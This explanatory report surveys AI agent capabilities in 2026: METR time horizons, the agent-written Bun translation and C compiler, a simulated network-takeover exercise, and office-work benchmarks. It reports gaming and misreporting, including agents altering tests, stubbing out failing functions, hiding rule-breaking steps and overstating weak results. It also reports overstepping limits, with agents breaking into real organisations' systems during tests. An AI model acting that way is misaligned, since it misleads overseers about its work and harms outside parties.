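The last figure comes from a new set of tasks. By the spring of 2026 the best models could do most of METR's existing tasks, and its tracker carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next round of results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits The Information, reports that models such as Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working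 week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 600-fold between GPT-4 and Astra, doubling every four and a half months. The pace since February has been similar, at about one doubling every four months, though the change of tasks makes this comparison uncertain.

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that AI's time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, but suspected that progress had recently sped up. They extrapolated that the horizon would reach one month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon that started at 40 hours and doubled every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours around April 2027.

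*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so much faster than everything else. Growth had not slowed by November, when time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

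A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Much of the progress between GPT-4 and o1 falls within this flat range, so the trend line may overstate the gains made by models of those years compared with later ones.

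### How precise are the horizons?

METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For Opus 4.6, Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the upper end, and it had very few left. Small decisions in the analysis therefore matter more. A correction that METR (2026) made in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent but affected earlier ones less.

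The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. If METR chooses tasks that are unusually easy for AI, it will overestimate every model's horizon, and the line on the chart will move up without becoming steeper. The same is true if all the human times are too long by the same factor. But errors that grow with the length of the task would change the slope. Kwa acknowledges that most of the longer tasks on the original list had estimated times rather than measured ones. The working-week figure is open to the same doubt because it also relies partly on estimates.

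Some agents pass a task without doing it, for example by finding the answer or altering the test. METR uses keyword searches and language models to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. Suppose that in six runs an agent succeeds honestly three times, cheats twice and fails once. Its success rate is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 83 per cent if it counts as success, and 75 per cent if METR leaves those runs out. In June 2026, METR got three different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating, and did not consider the figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate an agent's ability, because some of those runs might have succeeded honestly if the shortcut had been closed.

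People fail at long tasks too. In the 2025 paper, barely half of the human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded (286 of 558). METR ignored the failures when it calculated how long the tasks take. Kwa says that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and that counting a failed attempt as evidence of a longer task would have raised the task lengths, and with them AI's horizons. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, participants discuss whether AI's success now falls with task length as gradually as people's does. One participant thought that this had basically happened with Claude 4.5. If the two success curves are almost parallel, they can cross at an absurdly large task length, so an enormous horizon based on that crossing would tell us little about what AI can do.

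### Is human time the right yardstick?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but argues that the time a person needs is a poor measure of how hard a problem is. AI can do some things in seconds that would take a person weeks, and it fails at others that take a person moments, such as reading a clock. Kwa and colleagues found, however, that average success across their tasks falls quite regularly as the logarithm of human time rises, with an R² of about 0.8. But the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found supports Marcus for tasks between two and 30 minutes, where length is almost unrelated to difficulty.

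The time a task takes a person is also a less useful measure of difficulty outside the fields where METR first tested it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, using less reliable data. According to Kwa, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On one set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it, and he doesn't know why.

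In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and claims that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many office workers. He objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic. For the second point, he cites METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, so there is little room for value judgements. No task requires the agent to cooperate or compete with anyone, few limit its resources, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences.

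A biased sample would mostly shift all the horizons together. The point about realism is more serious. Kwa and colleagues tested it by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on equally long clean ones, but improved at about the same rate on both, so messiness appeared to delay progress rather than stop it. This test was limited because METR scored even the messiest tasks automatically. When METR later assessed work as a whole instead of only running automated tests, agents' success dropped substantially.

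### The gap between tests and daily work

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with data from AI companies. On real tasks inside the companies, AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time at about nine minutes of work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward because some failures came from vague instructions or broken tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

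Much of that gap could come from whose work is timed. METR's professionals had never seen the projects before, whereas a company's staff know their own code. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a few of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI's success matched what the contractors' times would predict. So a 40-hour task on METR's scale might take an experienced insider two to eight hours.

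That would leave AI between about two and seven times worse at OpenAI's work than METR's tests suggest. The rest of the gap presumably comes from vague goals, dependence on other people and results that no program can score. The results are less discouraging at a 50 per cent success rate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* puts the share of those tasks completed without help at 46 per cent in October, so the 50 per cent horizon for OpenAI's own work was probably around two hours. Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of an employee's day, but a task that takes a skilled researcher two hours is not trivial in length.

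In its November update, METR also tested models on work that a program can't score. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new kinds of task and was not surprised by the failures. Two tasks are a small sample of what judgement involves, but the results are consistent with the earlier ones on messy work.

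Difficulty can also be measured in money. For the contest to train a small language model faster, METR calculated what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice on a smaller budget, and people are on a larger one. The Decoder reports that METR's estimates for the six models ranged from nothing to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1 per cent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains from two older models were noise. METR valued human work at $150 an hour, so at the highest estimate an agent could compete with about 22 hours of it, or nearly three working days.

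This measure doesn't need a pass mark, and it includes the cost of running the agent, which a time horizon leaves out. It still requires a measurable improvement, such as a faster program. METR's staff had no numerical measure of quality for the tests the models designed, so they had to read each one to judge it.

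## What long and complex work have agents completed?

By late 2026, the best models' time horizon on METR's tests was about a working week. Companies and researchers have also given agents single projects that would take people months or years, and several have published detailed accounts of them.

### Translating half a million lines of code

Bun is a free program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million monthly downloads. Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and uses it inside Claude Code, its programming agent. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves when the program no longer needs it. Forgetting to release memory wastes it, and releasing it twice or too early can crash the program. The Rust language releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that would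 use memory after releasing it.

In May 2026, Sumner had agents translate Bun from Zig into Rust. The job covered 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files and took 11 days, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, with up to about 64 copies working at once.

Before any agent wrote code, he spent three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide for the other copies. He then tried the method on three files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two more looked for mistakes, and a fourth fixed them. The reviewers did not see the writer's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong.

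The full run went wrong within two minutes because copies working in the same folder began to undo each other's changes. Sumner banned the commands responsible and started again. When the agents had written all the code, none of it worked, and at one point the compiler listed about 16,000 errors. The 64 copies divided these among themselves, but some removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

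Bun's tests then showed what still needed fixing. They were written in TypeScript, so they could run on either version of Bun, and on Linux they make almost 1.4 million checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in the two days after the first full run. On May 14, with every test passing on all platforms, Sumner made the Rust code Bun's main version.

The agents' work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, not counting Sumner's time. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. At 2,000 hours each and $150 an hour, the rate METR uses for human work, they would have cost $900,000. Nobody has tested his estimate, and he works for the company that made the model. But even if his estimate is three times too high, the job would have taken one engineer a year.

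### How good is the new Bun?

By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the translation had introduced, about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs an instruction placed inside a certain kind of check, while Rust leaves the equivalent check, and any instruction inside it, out of the released version. One such instruction tracked files for a feature that updates a web page as a programmer edits it, so the feature worked in test builds but sometimes failed in the released version. In another case, an agent left a temporary value in the code, with a comment marking it as temporary, and no later agent replaced it. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached the limit.

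Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, doubts that passing the tests could show that a million lines of new code, most of which people had not read, were correct. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, is openly hostile to Sumner, but his argument is good. He asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests were thorough enough to catch everything. Tests catch only the mistakes somebody thought to look for, and these tests missed the 19 new bugs. Even so, Kelley writes of Sumner, "But he did it", and admits that he had not believed the technology could manage the translation.

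Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports another complaint, that Bun's developers changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says they didn't skip or delete any tests, but that does not rule out changing them. Some changes may have been legitimate. One test expected Bun to give up on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, and the Rust version failed the test because it read the file successfully.

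Anthropic began shipping the Rust version inside Claude Code in June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison checked his own copy and found the names of 563 Rust files in it. In Sumner's measurements, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory after packaging the same small project 2,000 times, while the new one was using 609. Careful engineering might also have fixed such leaks in Zig, as Kelley would argue, but that doesn't make the translation worse.

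The stable release took much longer than 11 days. It came out on August 20, 14 weeks after the translation became the main version. Piirainen, a long-time user, complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* about a series of missed dates beginning with July 7. He also counted more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision, and thought the amount of code marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its checks, defeated the purpose of the project. Sumner put that share at about 4 per cent of the code. Some of the delay was for other work, since *Bun 1.4* (2026), by Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, lists many new features and more than 2,900 fixed issues. Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) describes an October update that fixed 166 more. Neither count separates faults caused by the translation from older ones.

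The new code also closely follows the structure of the Zig original. A commenter on a Zig forum, in a thread also called *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, argues that the $165,000 paid for only part of a proper rewrite, because somebody still has to turn the result into code that a Rust programmer would write. Sumner plans to do this gradually. In 11 days, the agents produced a working replacement for a large program that people rely on, though they did not finish everything.

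### A compiler from scratch

Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude write a C compiler, a smaller project with less supervision. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that it took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The copies had no internet access, although their training data probably included the code of existing compilers. No copy was in charge of the others. Each claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the others' work and removed the file. A new session then started and picked the next task.

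Carlini wrote none of the compiler and put most of his effort into the tests. Each session began with no memory of the project, so he told the agents to keep progress notes. The agents also had no sense of time and could spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run a 1 or 10 per cent sample. Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up stricter automatic checks to block such changes.

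The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile Linux for three families of processor, as well as several databases and the game Doom. It passed 99 per cent of the tests in most of the compiler test suites Carlini used, but it was not ready to replace a real compiler. Even with all its optimisations on, its programs ran slower than those GCC, the standard free compiler, produced with optimisation off. The parts that do the final steps of turning code into a program were unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration. On one family of processors, Linux needs start-up code that fits in 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiled that code instead. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but did not fully succeed, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of what the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do.

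Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler LLVM, reviewed the code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) describes him as generally impressed. Lattner saw the project as evidence that AI automates the writing of code, which makes software design and long-term maintenance more important.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built an exercise in which an agent must complete 32 steps to take control of a simulated company network. The institute estimated that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Progress depends more directly on earlier success than in a compiler project, where a later session can repair many mistakes. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps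 per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

If every step were equally hard and every failure final, an agent would need to succeed at each step about 96 per cent of the time to finish in 30 per cent of attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show how the agent would do against a well-protected company. But during tests in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real organisations that were not involved in the tests.

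### Agents that look for better training methods

Anthropic has also tested agents on research into alignment failures, which are behaviours that developers don't want from a model, such as agreeing with a user's false belief or inventing facts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to find training methods that would reduce ten such failures in small language models.

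Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. A copy would read earlier results, propose a method and write it up before seeing how well it worked. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. All five shared a leaderboard and could build on each other's code. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

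(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the small model's score before training, and a perfect score is 1. A method that raises a model from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score, so it gets 0.5. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these results over three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results make it unlikely that the agents had only found ways to score well on one set of tests.

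Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs after each score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, which suggests that succeeding on the first attempt is hard.

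The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods were scored with some random error, the luckiest would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose what to measure, let agents search for methods, and then refine the best ones.

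An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents running for the full 48 hours cost $960, plus the hardware for training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time. Monitoring software flagged 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs for cheating, and the researchers excluded them. In these runs, agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hidden a step that broke the rules.

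### The same model without a score to maximise

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on research that no program could score. They chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that were not yet public. An agent received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing power for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and the researchers who wrote the original then reviewed it.

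The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave their papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with ideas much like those of the original researchers and tested them on small or artificial datasets. They got negative results and presented these results as substantial findings, though the experiments were too small to support that.

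They also managed the project badly. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They stopped with less than half the model budget spent and hours still left, although their papers did not meet their own standard for success. As instructed, they had other AI systems review their drafts. These reviewers identified many of the faults that people later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. They also ignored the conference's page limit.

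Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so the original scaffold was probably not to blame. The reviewers could have been biased, since they knew an AI had written the papers and they had their own preferred way of answering the questions. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results suggested that about half the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. But the AI reviewers, which the agents consulted dozens of times, never recommended acceptance either, so bias alone is unlikely to explain such low scores.

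Both models have since had more capable successors, so the result applies to mid-2026. It also covers only two questions. If agents could answer half of all such questions well, they would still fail both of two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time.

### Why some projects worked

The agents in the alignment experiment used the same model as those that wrote the failed papers, and the main difference was the feedback they got. In the alignment experiment, every attempt received a score within about an hour, and the agents could drop methods that scored badly. An agent writing a paper had to judge for itself whether an experiment was worth doing and whether the result was good enough.

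Software tests serve the same purpose as those scores. Each of the 16,000 errors in the Bun project showed an agent which file to look at and what was wrong. Agents can also use tests to decide when to stop, which the agents writing papers judged badly. Mitchell Hashimoto, a well-known programmer quoted in Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, said Fable was best at "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions".

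Sumner and Carlini also had a working program to compare with. When a piece of Zig code was unclear, an agent could check what the old Bun did. To help Carlini's agents find bugs, GCC compiled most of Linux and Claude's compiler handled the few remaining files. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to be in those files. Most new products have no such reference. The alignment agents managed with a reliable score and no reference, so a reference isn't always necessary.

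Money also mattered, since $165,000 paid for two reviews of every line and many rounds of repair. But more money probably would not have saved the two papers, because their agents left more than half their model budget unspent.

Experts in the subject set up each successful project. Gergely thinks that repeating the Bun translation elsewhere would take a motivated engineer who knows the code, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. Many companies lack at least the tests.

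### Why showcases don't give a success rate

People tend to publish the projects that worked. Suppose agents succeed at a certain kind of large project 5 per cent of the time. If 20 companies each try one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Readers would then see one impressive report and nothing about the other attempts, and the report would look much the same if agents succeeded nearly every time.

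Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers, announce the ones that a conference accepts, and never mention the rest. One company, Sakana, did disclose that it had submitted three papers to a 2025 workshop and that one scored high enough for acceptance. Carlini also reported that he had given the same compiler project to earlier Claude models, and that most could barely produce a working compiler. When OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium problems, it disclosed that it had tried all six open ones.

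The institute reported all ten attempts at the British network exercise, which gives a success rate, but only for one task. *Static analysis-guided agentic AI translation enables Rust as a full stack bioinformatics* (2026) gives a rough idea of how far the Bun result extends. It concludes that agents can translate most biology programs into Rust, but not all. The agents tended to copy data in memory needlessly, and code translated from C needed another round of rewriting to gain Rust's safety guarantees. Estimating how often agents succeed at ordinary work requires a sample of jobs that were not chosen for their results.

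### Were these tasks trivial?

One well-documented counterexample is enough to refute the claim that agents can do only trivial tasks, though a showcase is a poor guide to what they usually do. The Bun translation was not trivial in any sense of the word. It would have taken people a very long time, it required expert knowledge of two programming languages, and a bad result would have affected millions of users. Even Zig's creator, who had good reason to belittle it, accepts that it happened.

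There is some truth in the objection that the agents did many small tasks rather than one large one. If three engineers would have needed 6,000 hours in total, that is only about four hours per file, well within the best models' time horizon. But four hours of expert work is not trivial, and the files had to work together. The trickiest errors came from circular dependencies between parts of the program, and the agents had to reorganise the code to remove them. The compiler was even harder to split into small, separate jobs, because its parts had to produce a working Linux together.

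People built the checks and directed the work in these projects, but they wrote hardly any of the code. Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions whenever they went wrong, and Carlini's tests guided everything his agents did. These were real contributions, but they don't show that people did the difficult part. A manager who sets a goal and checks the result has not done the employees' work, and a good specification does not make that work trivial. The developer Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks it undersells the Bun project to call it easy because there was an old version to compare with.

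The evidence suggests that in mid-2026, agents could complete very large projects when a computer could check their progress, but did poor work on open-ended research where they had to judge their progress themselves. The claim that they handle only trivial tasks is therefore false.

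## What share of ordinary paid work can agents do?

Agents have completed some very large projects, but anyone thinking of giving them work also needs to know how often they succeed. Since 2024, several groups have tried to measure this by having agents attempt every job in a sample of real or realistic work. The best scores found range from about one job in six to three in four, mainly because the groups sampled different kinds of work.

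### Freelance projects

The lowest of those scores comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects assembled by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork, paying $41 on average for a sample of past work (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Each project consists of the client's brief, the files the client supplied, and what the freelancer delivered. Half the projects took the freelancer 11.5 hours or less, but some took far longer, so the average was 29 hours. The median price was $200, and the whole set was worth about $144,000.

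One client wanted five short 3D animations to advertise a pair of earbuds, along with the 3D models. The brief included pictures of the earbuds and their charging case and listed the features to show, such as a removable stem that lets the owner replace the battery. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on the job, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), which compares three of these tests.

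GPT-5 was one of the models that attempted the earbuds project, and it failed. Three evaluators judge each attempt separately, and the majority decides. Each evaluator reads the brief, looks at the freelancer's work and then opens the AI's files. They have up to 20 minutes to decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the job they had paid for, and whether it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did. A project can only pass or fail, so four excellent animations without the fifth would probably have failed too.

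Agents failed almost every project in the first round. The best, a commercial agent called Manus, completed six of the 240 (2.5 per cent), and GPT-5 completed four. The six that Manus completed were worth $1,720 in total, or about $290 each, less than half the average price.

That first round probably understated what the models could do. Brand and Burnham point out that agents had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. An attempt cost only $2.34 on average, for a job priced at hundreds of dollars.

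By the summer of 2026 the best score had risen to 15.8 per cent, or 38 projects, achieved by Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports this result, along with 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1 per cent. The agents now had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for changes.

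Better conditions explain only part of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a longer time limit and more software, and it scored only about 4 per cent. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 ran in the same kind of scaffold, so the gap between them comes mostly from the models. Fable 5 did, though, have a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, because it costs more for the same amount of text. Chance also affects scores based on 240 projects, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from about 11 to 20 per cent. These results do not include GPT-6 Astra or the other models released that autumn.

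### Professional tasks, judged blind

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gave a much more favourable picture of the models of 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, basing them on their own work in 44 occupations, including law, accounting, nursing and journalism. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, though half take four hours or less. At the median wage for the occupation, the average task is worth $391. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and used these for its main results.

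In one published task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The model receives the request and a spreadsheet of prices, and must search the web for the applicable World Health Organization standards and produce a new spreadsheet.

To score a task like this, Patwardhan and colleagues took three attempts from each model. Three people who work in the occupation compared each attempt with a human expert's version, without labels, and said which they preferred or called it a tie. A model whose quotes won three of the nine comparisons, tied one and lost five would have a win-or-tie rate of 44 per cent on the task. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect, because graders could recognise some models by their style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

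Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6 per cent of its work rated as good as the expert's or better. Because a competitor's model came first, it is less likely that OpenAI designed the test to favour its own. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent by February 2026, with 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties.

A high win rate saves less time than one might expect, because somebody has to check the work. Suppose an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

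M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R the time for the review, w the model's win rate and H the time the expert would need alone. For the published tasks, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 per cent and worked about 90 times as fast as the expert, so M was only four or five minutes. The total comes to about 360 minutes, which makes the expert just 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5 per cent of the time, the expert would have been slower than without any help. At a success rate of 74 per cent and the same times, the expert would be about 1.85 times as fast.

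### Banking, consulting and law

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) contains 480 tasks devised by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers, which take an expert about two hours on average. In GDPval, the model gets only the files it needs, but in APEX-Agents the relevant files are mixed in with duplicates, half-finished work and documents from unrelated projects. In one task, the agent has to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European privacy law, and the folders also contain another client's files and privacy laws from other places.

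Another AI model marks the work against a list of criteria. An agent must meet every criterion to pass a task, according to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which used the test to compare ways of giving agents tools. An agent that met nine out of ten criteria on every task would therefore pass none, although it would score 90 per cent if the test counted criteria instead of tasks.

At the test's launch in January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24 per cent of the tasks on its first attempt. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the record to 30 per cent. Brand and Burnham suspect that these scores understate what models can do, because models must use 79 unfamiliar tools in the scaffold, many of which only repackage standard software they can already use. The tasks may also be unusually difficult, since their creators used language models to help make them harder.

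### A simulated company and an ordinary desktop

An older test, *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), placed agents in a small imitation software company with its own internal websites, files and chat system. Language models played the other employees, and an agent sometimes had to talk to them to finish a task. A scoring program gave partial credit for each checkpoint an agent reached, according to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a later test built on the same company. The best agent completed 30 per cent of the tasks, including many of the simpler ones, but longer and harder tasks were beyond it. Those agents are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

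OSWorld 2.0 tests whether agents can use a computer the way an office worker does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contrasts them with the short, narrow tasks in earlier tests. The new tasks require specialised programs, and the agent has to carry information from one program to another. At launch in June 2026, the best agent fully completed 20.6 per cent of them.

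OpenAI later reported 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but those scores include credit for partly finished work, so they can't be compared with the 20.6 per cent. An agent that did 70 per cent of every task but finished none would score 70 per cent with partial credit and zero without it. OpenAI's two scores can be compared with each other. Astra's work was modestly better than Sol's, and it was much faster, taking about 40 minutes per task instead of about 75. Scores from different research groups are also hard to compare because the groups give agents different tools. The agents tested at launch worked mostly through the screen, while *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold that also lets the agent type commands, which can be much quicker than clicking through menus.

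| Test | Typical human time | What counts as success | Best score at first | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours (average) | Most of three evaluators think a client would accept it | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (summer 2026) |
| GDPval | 7 hours (average) | An expert rates it at least as good as another expert's work | 47.6% (autumn 2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
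| APEX-Agents | 2 hours (average) | It meets every criterion on a list | 24% (January 2026) | 30% (February 2026) |
| TheAgentCompany | Not stated | The agent completes the task | 30% | None given |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 1.6 hours (median) | The agent completes the whole piece of work | 20.6% (June 2026) | None on the same basis |

### Why did GPT-5 do so much better on GDPval?

GPT-5 won 39 per cent of its comparisons on GDPval and completed 1.7 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Someone's idea of what the model could do would depend heavily on which figure they had seen.

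The scoring rules don't clearly explain this, because GDPval's rule is in one respect stricter than the Index's. In GDPval, a fellow professional compares the work with an expert's, and a usable quote that is slightly worse loses. The Index fails a complete piece of work for low quality only if it is so much worse that a paying client would refuse it.

Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. These experts rated about 29 per cent of it unfit for use, preferred GPT-5's version in 23 per cent of cases, and considered most of the rest acceptable but weaker than the human's. Because GPT-5 lost at most 61 per cent of its comparisons, less than a fifth of all its work was unfit for use. If GDPval had measured whether the work was acceptable, GPT-5 might have scored around 80 per cent, and the gap between the two tests would have been even wider.

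Partial credit doesn't explain much of the gap either. GDPval averages its judges' verdicts, so a task can count as partly won, while the Index uses a majority vote. If exactly one judge in three preferred the AI's work on every task, the AI would score 33 per cent by averaging and zero by majority vote. But the Index's evaluators agreed with each other 94 per cent of the time, so few projects can have failed because of a split vote.

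A better explanation is the kind of file each test requires. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, and much of the work is research and writing. The Index leans heavily towards video, 3D models, architectural drawings and graphic design. The few projects that agents completed in the first round mostly suited their abilities, such as making sound effects for a retro video game, designing a logo, writing a report or programming an interactive chart. Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects and including them would have revealed little. Leaving them out is sensible for a test meant to stay useful for years, but it makes the score lower than it would be for a representative sample of freelance work.

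The software available to the agents made visual work even harder for them. Photoshop and some other standard design programs don't run on the Linux computers used for the Index, so agents had to use free alternatives. One scaffold's instructions strongly encouraged agents to use a particular video generator that often garbled written text, and those errors counted against the agent.

How completely the instructions describe the result also matters. Both tests give the agent all the information it needs to start, and experts considered 89 per cent of GDPval's instructions well specified. But a price list largely determines what a correct quote contains, whereas the earbuds brief requires "high-quality" and "engaging" animations, and the agent has to work out what those words mean on the screen. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to 42 per cent of the original length, omitting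 details such as where to find certain data, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context, which employees routinely have to do.

The difference in length explains less than it seems to. Win rates on GDPval fell as tasks got longer, but on the Index, agents did no worse on tasks that had taken freelancers longer. The Center for AI Safety therefore concluded that a time horizon would describe these results poorly. For example, a skilled person can transcribe music quickly, but agents still can't do it.

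### How the work failed

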